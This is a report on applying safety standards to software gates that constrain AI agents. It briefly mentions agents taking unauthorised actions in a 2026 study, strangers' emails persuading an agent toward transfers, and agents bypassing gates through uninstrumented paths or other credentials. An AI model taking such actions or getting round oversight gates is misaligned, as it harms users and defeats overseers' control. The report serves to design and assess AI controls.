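*Intent Contracts* (2026) compared gated arrangements with a strong model working alone. When a reviewing model could see the user's intent, 18 of 96 runs included an unauthorised action and 59 remained incomplete. When a trusted model executed written contracts, 29 runs included an unauthorised action and 32 remained incomplete. No gated arrangement had fewer unauthorised actions than the strong model alone, so a developer who claims that a gate reduces harm should also report what happens when it is switched off. These gates relied on language models' judgement,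 so the results don't apply to a simple cap on transfers.

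## What established safety standards require of gating software

The developers of EBL-Core decided which tests to run and when they had run enough. In aviation and heavy industry, standards largely settle both questions, based on how much harm a failure could do. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Standards give guidance on how to prove that a system complies with regulations, but according to the paper, most give little guidance on autonomy or uncertainty. That is less of an obstacle for a gate than for an agent, because a policy engine that compares numbers is ordinary software, whatever it controls.

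### From a hazard to a demand for evidence

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems. In its basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover that an operator lifts to clean it. Engineers first use a hazard analysis to identify what could go wrong and what the machine must do about it. In this case, if someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. This requirement is the safety function. They then use a risk assessment to determine how certain it must be that the function will work. This depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and on whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. In the example, the required certainty is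 the second of four levels. The engineers have to settle both the function and its level before they design anything.

The level therefore applies to a function in a particular setting, and the same code can need very different evidence in another. The assistant's test, *spent + v ≤ c*, could also limit a patient's daily radiation, with doses in place of euros. (Dose control in radiotherapy is one of the guide's examples.) An error in the assistant costs its user money, which she may get back, but the same error in the hospital could kill a patient.

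IEC 61508 may require nothing for the assistant. It defines safety in terms of physical injury and damage to health. Engineers can also apply it where a failure would only be expensive, but it doesn't cover a system that needs less than its lowest safety integrity level, and a cap on a household account probably needs less. The comparison that follows assumes that the same gate, with the same cap and judge, is used where its failure could hurt people.

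### Levels A to E in aviation

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls it an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. An applicant who chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects.

A safety assessment of the aircraft assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the applicant must meet, such as showing that the source code complies with the requirements. It also determines how many of these objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking.

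| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives (with independence) | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 (30) | Every condition shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 (18) | Every decision taken both ways |
| C | Major | 62 (5) | Every statement executed |
| D | Minor | 26 (2) | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

Approval at one level doesn't carry over to a higher one. If a developer wants to reuse Level C software on an aircraft that requires Level B, the FAA expects the developer to upgrade the software and its whole development process. Even at the same level, the developer has to deal with any safety problems from earlier installations before reusing the software.

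At Level A, the applicant has to trace requirements in both directions. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes a chain from system requirements through high-level and low-level software requirements to the source code, with tests attached. For the cap, the forward trace starts with "no account receives more than 500 euros a day", continues with "keep one counter for each account and date", and ends at the line that contains *spent + v ≤ c* and the tests of that line. The backward trace starts with the code. If a programmer has left in a switch that turns the cap off for debugging, the switch may work as intended, but no requirement explains it, so a reviewer records it as extraneous code and the applicant has to deal with it.

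A small policy engine can pass this kind of review, but the judge can't, at least below the level of "recognise personal data". Nobody can identify which weights make it detect a hospital appointment, or which requirement a particular weight serves. Zietsman cites a report for EASA that concluded that the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning is statistical.

### What structural coverage can miss

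Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. The gate's decision on a transfer has two conditions: the user has not revoked access, and *spent + v ≤ 500*. Level A coverage needs tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. Three are enough:

1. Access granted, 320 on the counter, a proposal of 150. The gate should allow it.
2. Access revoked, the same amounts. The gate should block it.
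3. Access granted, 510 on the counter, a proposal of 10. The gate should block it.

A gate with the programmer's error, *spent ≤ 500*, passes all three tests with full Level A coverage. A boundary test, with 470 on the counter and a proposal of 40, exposes the error. Testers under DO-178C therefore derive their tests from the requirements, including boundary values, and use coverage to find code those tests missed.

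Coverage is even less useful to a certifier assessing the judge, because the program that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions. Testing it on a handful of emails could execute nearly every statement and produce a near-perfect coverage report, even if the judge recognised nothing it was meant to detect.

Independence is easier to arrange for both parts of the gate. EBL-Core's team could hand its tests to other people. Outsiders could also label emails for the judge, though they would first have to agree on what counts as personal data.

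The 500-euro limit and the approved list need their own evidence, because changing them can change the gate's behaviour without any change to the program. DO-178C calls such settings parameter data items, and the FAA expects the applicant to have an approved process for them. The FAA's guidance on software that operators load in the field also suits policy updates. The operator must be able to verify which version is installed, protect it against corruption or partial loading, and prevent anyone from accidentally starting the loading function during flight. For the assistant, the last requirement would rule out replacing the approved list while an email is waiting for a decision.

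### When a proof may replace a test

DO-333 is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, and an applicant can't use it by itself. It allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests under three main conditions. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The method must be sound, which means it never reports that a property is true when it might be false. And the applicant must state and justify every assumption.

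Coverage measures tests, so an applicant who replaces tests with proofs must instead show that the analysis covers every requirement, that the requirements are complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or purposeless code.

The induction proof that the cap's counter never exceeds 500 is a good candidate, provided it also holds for the program that runs. Suppose the program stores amounts in cents as 32-bit signed integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The counter stands at 47,000 cents (470 euros), and the agent proposes a transfer of exactly that maximum, about 21 million euros. On typical hardware the sum wraps round:

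*47,000 + 2,147,483,647 → −2,147,436,649*.

This is less than 50,000, so the gate allows the transfer. The proof still holds for whole numbers in mathematics, but it doesn't apply to the machine's numbers until somebody proves that overflow can't happen or adds a check on the proposed amount.

Even with a proof about the source code, the applicant still has to test the compiled program on the target hardware, because the proof assumes that the processor, memory and interfaces behave as described. For the gate, these tests would cover the clock, the connection to the bank and the time each decision takes.

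Formal analysis can also cover neural networks. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has a look-up table as its specification. Zietsman describes how engineers can verify that a neural network's output matches the table across the whole range of inputs. The guarantee holds only if the table's assumptions hold, including perfect sensors and limits on how the other aircraft manoeuvres. The judge has no such table, and if someone could write down the right answer for every possible email, the gate could use that list instead of the judge.

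### Qualifying a compiler or a proof checker

A faulty tool can put an error into software or fail to find one. DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool, which means producing evidence that it does its job reliably. An applicant needs this evidence when the tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. The five tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. According to the FAA's table, a tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software needs TQL-1 for Level A software and TQL-4 for Level D. A tool that can only fail to detect an error usually needs TQL-5, but it needs TQL-4 for Level A or B software if the applicant also relies on its results to skip other work.

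A compiler produces the program that runs on the aircraft, so it could in principle need TQL-1. Applicants usually test the compiled program instead of qualifying the compiler. If proofs about the source code replaced those tests, applicants would have to qualify the compiler or show in another way that the compiled program keeps the proved properties. The seL4 team showed this for some configurations by verifying the machine code.

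For Tether's proofs, Lean's kernel would be a checking tool at TQL-5 or TQL-4. The language model that wrote the proofs is unreliable, but it wouldn't need qualification because the kernel checks everything it writes. The personal-data judge can't be exempted in the same way, because it has no kernel to check its answers. It also makes decisions while the gate is running, so it has to meet the requirements for operational software rather than those for development tools.

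Zietsman, drawing on a booklet published by the tool company AdaCore, explains what triggers requalification:

- If the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are all unchanged, the existing qualification stands.
- If only the environment has changed, the applicant has to show that the new one is equivalent.
- If the tool itself has changed, an impact analysis determines how much of the qualification the applicant must renew.

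The FAA's rules for tools qualified under the older DO-178B similarly call for an impact analysis when the tool, its environment or the aircraft's software changes.

Impact analysis works well for the policy engine. If a programmer changes how the gate resets its counter at midnight, the traces show which requirements and tests the change affects. But if a provider replaces the language model behind the judge, any of the judge's answers may change. The analysis can't narrow the effect down to a few requirements, so the operator would have to repeat the whole evaluation after each replacement.

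### Protection separate from control in IEC 61508

The IEC's guide distinguishes a safety-related system from the equipment's ordinary control system, and the two may be separate. A control system that also carries out safety functions is itself safety-related and has to meet the same requirements. If the assistant's cap existed only as an instruction in the model's prompt, the language model would be the safety-related system. With a separate gate, engineers can leave the model out of the claim about the cap, much as ASTM F3269 does with an unverified autopilot.

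The parts of the gate also need to be separated from each other. When one system carries out several safety functions, the requirements for the highest level apply to the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent. If the cap needed level 2 and the personal-data rule only level 1, a judge running inside the same program would have to meet level 2 too. The judge could also stop the cap from working by using up all the memory. An annex in the IEC's 2025 draft of the standard's software part describes techniques for keeping software elements on one computer from interfering with each other's memory or timing.

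IEC 61508 calls its levels safety integrity levels, or SILs. *SIL Part 3*, from the industrial instrument maker PR electronics, gives each level as a range of risk-reduction factors. A factor of 100 means the function fails one in every 100 times it is needed. The standard sets this kind of target for functions needed no more than once a year, and an hourly failure rate for those needed more often.

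| Level | Risk reduction | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The table ends at SIL 4, and a draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), doesn't allow a target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system. These limits reflect what the IEC thinks relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

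Suppose the judge misses 5% of the emails that break the rule. If the assistant drafted such an email less than once a year, the risk reduction would be 20, which is in the band for SIL 1. If it drafted one a week, the rate would be

*0.05 / 168 hours ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour*,

which is about 30 times too high for SIL 1. The same judge can therefore fall inside or outside the band depending on how the agent behaves. A developer who reports only a miss rate hasn't supplied enough information to compare it with an hourly target.

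### Systematic capability

Even with a miss rate within the band, the judge wouldn't qualify for a SIL. Reeve's (2014) talk on this part of the standard, *Systematic Capability for Elements*, separates two kinds of failure. Hardware wears out at random times, but engineers can calculate how often it will fail. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, design or use. Software faults are systematic. For example, a gate with the faulty cap test lets the same oversized transfer through every time.

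The IEC's draft states that the probability of systematic failures can't in general be quantified. A manufacturer that meets all the standard's requirements may still claim that a safety function achieves its target. The claim therefore depends partly on trust that careful development produces fewer faults. Statistical evidence can add to this trust, but the higher safety integrity levels require a great many trials.

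Software and other components receive a systematic capability rating, from SC 1 to SC 4, which is a measure of confidence that the component avoids systematic failures well enough for the matching SIL. Reeve lists three routes to a rating: developing the component through a complete lifecycle with the prescribed techniques, justifying it as proven in use, or, for software that already exists, meeting a separate set of requirements.

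The prescribed techniques become more demanding as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. Project management is mandatory for system validation at every level, but only its more rigorous form requires validation to be independent of design. The standard recommends field experience, such as a long record without accidents, as evidence up to SIL 3 but advises against it at SIL 4, where an accident would be worst.

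A new policy engine could take the first route, since engineers can specify it completely and there is little code to review. Cedar's random tests and proofs would be useful evidence, though Amazon's engineers would still need the lifecycle records and an independent assessment. All three routes are difficult for the judge. The first requires a correct and comprehensive specification, which nobody has for personal data. Proof in use is weak evidence if the provider keeps changing the model or if users start writing different emails. The route for existing software requires evidence that the model's provider may not have or may not want to share.

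Adding more judges wouldn't solve this. Under the rule that Reeve explains, a redundant combination can claim at most one level more than its weakest member. Two components at SC 2 can reach SC 3 together, but adding a third doesn't raise the level further. The designer also has to justify the components' independence by analysing common causes of failure, which would be hard for language models trained on much of the same text. The rule only raises a level that components already have, so it can't help judges without any systematic capability.

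Each component also comes with a safety manual, and its systematic capability applies only if users follow the manual. In Reeve's example, a temperature sensor has SC 2 for measuring 0 to 100 °C when it is installed, used and maintained as its manual instructs. A policy engine's manual could state that the engine's answers are valid only while the facts supplied to it remain unchanged. Using the engine as in Peng and Wu's budget test, where about 81 transfers went through instead of 50, would then be outside the certified use.

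### The revision of IEC 61508

The current edition of Part 1, the general requirements, dates from April 2010 (IEC, 2010). Voting on the new editions of Part 1 and of Part 3, on software, is due to close on 13 November 2026. The changes listed in the catalogue entry for Part 1 (IEC, 2026) include new requirements on people's competence and on independence. The entry for Part 3 (IEC, 2026) lists clearer requirements for formal methods throughout development, and new ones for regression testing and support tools. All of these changes would affect a gate whose developers rely on Lean.

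The 2025 draft also says that the standard covers AI software in technology class I and, with additional requirements from another document, class II. These classes come from an ISO and IEC technical report. Class I is AI technology that developers can assure with existing safety standards, and it would include the cap's policy engine if anyone counted that engine as AI. Class III is technology for which nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods, and it probably includes a language-model judge. The draft lets engineers apply SILs to the hardware that runs class III software, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise a judge running on a SIL 3 computer even though the judge itself would have no SIL.

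### Decomposition, safety cases and attackers

Fisher and colleagues describe ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, as an adaptation of IEC 61508. Its levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, and it lets designers split a requirement between redundant parts. Two sufficiently independent parts at ASIL B can together meet an ASIL D requirement. The designer can also give one part the full ASIL D requirement and leave the other under ordinary quality management. This second split fits a gate well, because the policy engine has to meet ASIL D for the cap while the language model can remain an ordinary product. For the personal-data rule, the same split would put the whole ASIL D requirement on the judge, which can't meet it.

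UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It requires a safety case (also called an assurance case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument must address but doesn't prescribe a technology or test. A developer could therefore include the judge and argue, for example, that it only adds a check to a system that is safe without it. The developer would still have to convince an independent assessor. UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable miss rate for the judge, so the developer would also have to choose one and defend it.

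DO-178C and IEC 61508 mainly address accidents. The IEC's draft requires developers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis but leaves the countermeasures to other standards. This is a serious gap for an agent that reads emails from strangers. Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is a framework for evaluating a product's security. The developer writes a security target, which states what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions. An independent laboratory then examines the evidence and tries to break in, simulating an attacker whose skill and resources depend on the evaluation. The seven standard packages of requirements, EAL1 to EAL7, range from functional testing to a formally verified design.

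The cap could do well in such an evaluation, because a stranger's email can persuade the agent to propose a transfer but can't alter the sum. The judge has to read what the attacker writes, and if a laboratory failed to deceive it, that would prove as little as a tiger team's failure to break into a system. The developer writes the security target, so a buyer has to read it as well as the certificate. If the target includes the assumption that the agent has no other credentials, for example, the buyer has to establish complete mediation, meaning that every action the agent takes goes through the gate.

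### Zietsman's case for the governance document

Zietsman argues that the documents governing AI systems should meet requirements borrowed from aviation. He accepts that DO-178C doesn't work for the AI systems themselves, because their behaviour doesn't follow from requirements as ordinary code's does. But the documents, such as system prompts, policies and instruction files for coding agents, are fixed texts that people can check before deployment. His three proposed requirements, modelled on DO-178C and DO-330, are that a document should link each claim to evidence, declare the conditions under which it stops being valid, and define in advance what evidence would be sufficient. According to Zietsman, no regulator in nine sectors requires this of an individual governance document.

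Zietsman also promotes his own scoring system, PromptQ, which awards up to seven points for properties such as a definition of success and a limit on scope. Five AI models used it to score a sample of 34 governance documents, and 32 received less than 3.5. Only 37% had failed under an earlier five-point version. He attributes much of the increase to the longer scale, on which no document earned the new point for stating when it expires. He acknowledges that finding a gap with PromptQ doesn't validate it, and that nobody has yet linked low scores to actual failures. The missing expiry conditions are the most useful result, because anyone can check for them without accepting the rest of PromptQ.

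His account of the standards is broadly right but firmer than the standards bodies' own documents. He writes that IEC 61508 requires a safety case, but the IEC's draft only mentions one as a way of demonstrating conformity. He says DO-330 makes invalidation the default after a change, whereas the FAA's guidance on older tools calls for an impact analysis and in some cases lets the applicant continue with the existing qualification process. He dates all three of aviation's requirements to 1992, the year of DO-178B, but DO-330 dates from December 2011. He is also wrong that if aviation lacks such rules for governance documents, their absence from less rigorous sectors "follows with certainty", since another sector could have acted first. His survey of the other eight sectors supports this claim better, but he reports it only briefly.

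He considers the objection that a complete document can't control a system whose behaviour is partly random. He agrees, and claims only that a document with declared limits gives people a reason to review it when those limits are passed, which is still useful.

His division between documents and systems leaves out an important case for gates. The policy is a document that also determines what the engine does, so the cap can satisfy aviation's requirements for both documents and software. The judge's written instructions could meet his document requirements, but the judge itself would be as hard to certify as before. Making the judge always give the same answer to the same email wouldn't change this, because there would still be no traceable path from a requirement to the judge's weights.

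Zietsman also suggests, as future work, that documents declare the assumptions they depend on. The cap's policy could state that each recipient has only one account. When the plumber opens a second one, that assumption becomes false, even though the code and the policy haven't changed and no review date has passed. If the policy declares the assumption, the operator knows to check it whenever the assistant adds an account.

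## Standards being written for AI systems and agents

IEC 61508 and DO-178C provide a route to approval for the cap's policy engine but not for the personal-data judge. Committees for industrial equipment, road vehicles and aircraft are writing documents that may provide such a route for machine learning, but most were still drafts in October 2026. Specifications for gates on software agents have appeared faster, and they require less evidence.

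### Usage levels in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report from 2024, so it contains guidance but no requirements that a manufacturer could claim to meet. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report covers AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers develop one, and non-AI safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. A gate that uses an ordinary policy engine belongs to the last group.

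The report sorts uses of AI into levels by how directly the AI could affect safety. The table's right-hand column applies these levels to the assistant.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | The judge that blocks emails |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but without automated decisions | A model that warns the operator of faults in the gate |
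| B1, B2 | Only in the development of the system | A model that writes the policy engine's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | An agent that changes how often the gate has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of separation and control | An agent that can't weaken the gate's guarantee, whatever it proposes |

Engineers combine the usage level with the technology class (I, II or III), which depends on whether known methods can assure the technology. At level D, they can apply existing safety standards to any class. For class III technology at any other level, the report offers no adequate set of methods. If the agent's language model is in class III, existing methods are therefore enough at level D but not at level C.

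The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. An agent can easily do this, since the judge's place in the SIL 1 band depended on how often the agent drafted offending emails. But the cap's induction proof holds for any number of proposals. A designer could therefore argue that the same agent is at level D for the cap and level C for the personal-data rule, though an assessor might not accept this.

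Level D also requires real separation, such as a sandbox. After the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, an assessor should ask for evidence that the separation works.

At levels A to C, the AI may learn only during development. A judge that kept adjusting itself to users' corrections would gradually move away from the behaviour its developers had tested.

### Safety cages and their limits

TR 5469 describes three ways to contain an AI component, and designers can combine them. A monitor can switch to a simpler backup when it detects a problem. A supervision function, sometimes called a safety cage, can keep the component's outputs within limits. Or several models can vote.

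The cage is the closest to a gate. The report warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI component behaves like the limiter. The AI then adds no benefit. For moving machines, the limits usually have to depend on the machine's state, and the monitor must act while a safe state is still reachable, as the braking car's monitor did.

A monitor may itself use AI, but its designers then have to justify how independent it is of the system it watches. A judge built on the same language model as the agent would be hard to defend as independent. For redundant models, the report suggests using different development teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware, and running simulations to demonstrate that the models have no common cause of failure. Simulation can't demonstrate this, though, because it can find shared failures but can't rule them out.

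The report is more careful about error rates, noting that a statistical evaluation gives a confidence interval rather than a hard upper limit, and that the interval is valid only if the test data resemble the data in use. It sets no acceptable error rate. Developers derive one from the whole system's safety goal, then work out how much test data they need.

One piece of its advice can make the result harder to interpret. Where an event is rare but serious, the report recommends including more of it in the test data than would occur in use. Suppose 1% of the offending emails concern the user's health, and the judge misses 40% of those and 4% of the rest. Its miss rate in use is

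*0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.04 ≈ 4.4%*.

If health makes up half of the test emails, the measured rate is

*0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 22%*.

The second figure is useful because it draws attention to the more harmful mistakes. But an assessor can't compare it with the failure rates for a SIL without converting it back to the proportions in use.

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), an observation on the report, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. The empty class III column in the report's table supports this view.

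### From guidance to requirements in TS 22440

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, which will contain requirements. Its scope still includes non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German catalogue entry for Part 1. Engineers are to use the specification together with the functional safety standards that already apply. A gate's developer would therefore still have to meet IEC 61508 or its equivalent, including any failure target it sets.

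The British standards body BSI says TS 22440 is needed because the general functional safety standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology. TS 22440 applies to all kinds of AI unless it specifies otherwise, gives more detail on machine learning, and discusses in general terms how security threats can affect safety. An appendix covers classifying and qualifying AI tools, which would matter to a team that uses a language model to write its policy engine.

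TS 22440 was not finished by the middle of 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April, according to ISS's Serbian catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In June, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical products, still listed TS 22440 as a draft.

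### Cars and aircraft

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, supplements ISO 26262 for vehicle functions that use AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. It calls for developers to argue, with evidence, that the AI element is safe enough as used in the vehicle, but it sets no general failure rate. Its basic terms may still change, since ISO (2026) listed a proposal in February for a separate part on definitions and concepts.

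ISO/PAS 8800 becomes relevant when the AI element itself has to meet part of the requirement, as the judge would. It wouldn't replace the split of requirements between the policy engine and the language model under ISO 26262.

Aviation's standard for machine learning is still a draft. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that manufacturers want machine learning for tasks such as perception in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. A joint committee of EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and SAE International, its American counterpart, is preparing a standard for such systems, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, when EUROCAE invited comments on the draft (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for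 publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and use cases, and an analysis of what the standard leaves open on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

According to Zietsman, the draft ED-324 replaces DO-178C's demand for complete requirements with one for a complete description of the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. It requires traceability from a model to the data and training that produced it, rather than from code to requirements. It also replaces fixed behaviour with statistical limits on performance.

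For the judge, this would mean describing the languages, senders and kinds of email it must handle, recording which labelled emails were used to train it, and stating a limit on its misses. All three are possible, unlike tracing each weight to a requirement. The domain description would be the hardest to complete, because strangers decide what the assistant's incoming emails contain.

According to TR 5469, many trained systems are deterministic when they run, but their inputs vary in so many ways that engineers can usually describe their performance only statistically. This explains the difficulty better than EUROCAE's page, which says that AI systems, unlike other avionics software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

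ED-324 is a development standard, and an aviation authority decides whether to accept it as a way of meeting the law, as the FAA and EASA did with DO-178C. EASA is also preparing its own rules. Its notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07 proposes acceptable means of compliance and guidance on trustworthy AI, according to Zietsman. Applicants can't yet rely on these proposals. EASA also takes part in the EUROCAE committee and has used a machine learning research project to prepare its rules. The project examined whether training data are representative, whether a model's performance carries over to new data, and how robust the model is.

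On an aircraft, a policy engine without machine learning would still count as ordinary software under DO-178C, so the new documents matter mainly for gates that need a machine-learning model as a judge.

### European product law

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, a manufacturer can't approve a safety component by itself if the component uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated for this work. The same applies to a learning safety system built into a machine. A fixed rule that limits a robot's speed is outside this category. It is less clear whether the category includes a judge model that the manufacturer trained once and then froze. The regulation doesn't specify a failure rate for these components.

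The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, and the product needs third-party assessment under certain EU laws. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but doesn't set a number. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and it requires a design that lets people intervene in the system or stop it safely. These provisions come close to requiring a fallback, but they leave the technical details to standards.

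The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for AI systems in a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the European Commission publishes the reference of a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system whose provider follows that standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In December 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) was still trying to widen participation in the drafting through its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*. Whatever the committee decides, the standards would probably not cover a cap on a household account, because a failure of the cap doesn't endanger anyone's health or safety.

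### AARM's nine requirements

Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) is a specification for gates on software agents. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management*, published version 1.0 in February. The compliance company Vanta later transferred it to the CSAI Foundation, and Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reported that Errico would continue to lead the work. A system has to meet six requirements to claim the Core level:

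1. It intercepts every action before execution, with no way around it.
2. It keeps track of the agent's stated intent and previous actions.
3. It evaluates each action against a policy that takes this intent into account.
4. It can reach any of five decisions.
5. It produces a tamper-evident receipt for each action it evaluates.
6. It binds each receipt cryptographically to the agent's identity.

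The Extended level adds tracking how far the agent has drifted from its original intent, exporting records in a standard format, and limiting the agent's credentials to what each action needs.

The five decisions are to allow the action, deny it, modify it, "step up" (ask a person), or defer the action until more information is available. If a transfer would exceed the cap, the gate could deny it, reduce it or ask the user. It could defer a payment while the bank's record of an earlier one is uncertain.

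Three of these decisions create risks that the specification doesn't address. Besanson showed that a modified action has to go through all the gates again, and Fernandez showed that a person's approval can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. A deferred action can become outdated in the same way. AARM's nine requirements don't include a new check at execution or a single step that combines the check with the effect. A gate could therefore satisfy all nine and still let Alice's and Bob's simultaneous transfers exceed the team's budget. AARM also doesn't require the system to be safe after a refusal.

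The third requirement excludes any policy that evaluates actions without regard to intent, so a gate that enforced only the cap and the revocation rule, with a complete proof, couldn't claim even the Core level. A designer could add intent in a structured form, as EBL-Core does with the treasury's request, and compare the action with it exactly. But if the intent is a sentence such as "pay the plumber what I owe him", the gate needs a judge, the component for which safety engineers have the least evidence. AARM thus leads many designers to put a judge in the gate, and it sets no limit on the judge's misses or false blocks.

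Errico also lists eleven threats that a conforming system must address, but "address" must mean something weaker than "prevent". One threat is that an observer could infer information from the agent's behaviour or timing. Preventing this is close to enforcing non-interference, which a gate can't do. Another is gradual drift from the original intent, but the requirement written for that threat is optional at the Core level.

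The first requirement, complete interception, is the most important for a certifier and the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the document. AARM recognises four designs: a network gateway, instrumentation in the agent's software, hooks in the operating system's kernel, and interception by the platform's vendor. Errico acknowledges that instrumentation may miss actions that take uninstrumented paths, and Toyoda and colleagues found a similar weakness in simple gateways. Whether a product meets the requirement therefore depends on how the operator installs it, which a vendor can't control for every customer.

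### Who decides that a gate conforms

To claim conformance with AARM, a developer follows a testing protocol, compiles evidence for each requirement and sends it to the AARM Technical Working Group. The developer must also have contacted the group's community and run the system in production with real agents. The group then has up to 14 days to issue its report.

A conformance decision by the Cloud Security Alliance's working group is more than a developer's own word, but it isn't certification as an aviation authority would recognise it. According to the Alliance's *Technical Working Group* page, the same group drafts the requirements, defines and validates the testing protocol, reviews the evidence and governs the registry of builders. Builders can join the group, as can researchers and security practitioners. The group says it makes its conformance decisions in the open, which gives outsiders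 a chance to object. An independent laboratory with no part in writing the specification would be a stronger check.

Unlike an aircraft, which needs approval before it carries passengers, an AARM gate has to control real agents before the group will review it. Production use can reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss, but the first users take the risk. A conformance report could still help a buyer by confirming that a product has an interception point, signed receipts and all five decisions. The buyer would then have to ask for error rates and examine the installation.

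### What TRACE can prove about the software that ran

A receipt signed by the gate is only as trustworthy as the gate. If someone replaces the policy engine with a version that tests *spent ≤ c*, the replacement can still sign its wrong decisions. Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) uses hardware to deal with this problem. The company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation announced on 25 August that it would govern the specification, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported.

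The method relies on remote attestation. A processor with suitable security features takes a digest of the software it loads and signs the digest with a key that the software can't read. TRACE puts this evidence into a record that links the environment, the software, the policies applied, the classification of the data and the tools the agent used. It takes its roles from an existing internet standard: an attester produces the evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party decides how to act on the result. A public ledger can make later changes to the record detectable.

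For the assistant, a bank could compare the digest in the record with the digest of the policy engine an assessor had reviewed. If they matched and the hardware was sound, the bank would know that the reviewed program had run. This closes a gap in the signed records that Rhodes and Kang describe by tying the evidence about a program to the copy that made the decision. OPAQUE makes the same argument about the attack on Hugging Face, saying that a written policy and a sandbox's configuration don't prove which controls were in force.

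The company's chief executive goes further and says that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". TRACE can't control actions without a gate, because a record doesn't stop anything. It can prove what an assistant did only inside the measured environment. If the assistant sends a message through the user's open webmail page, the TRACE record can be genuine and still omit the message. Attestation also doesn't show that a program is correct, so if the reviewed engine had the faulty test from the start, the record would prove that the faulty engine ran.

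### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 differs from all of these because accredited bodies already certify organisations against it. Their auditors examine an organisation's management system, which covers who is responsible for AI, how the organisation assesses risks, which controls it has chosen, and whether it reviews and improves them. As Koch's work implies, the certificate doesn't show that the organisation's agents have a gate. If they do have one, the auditors may check that someone owns the policy and reviews incidents, but they don't have to prove that *spent + v ≤ c* is in the code or measure how often the judge misses.

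| Instrument | State in late 2026 | What it examines | Failure rate | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published guidance | Function and process | Derived from the system's goal | Nobody; it has no requirements |
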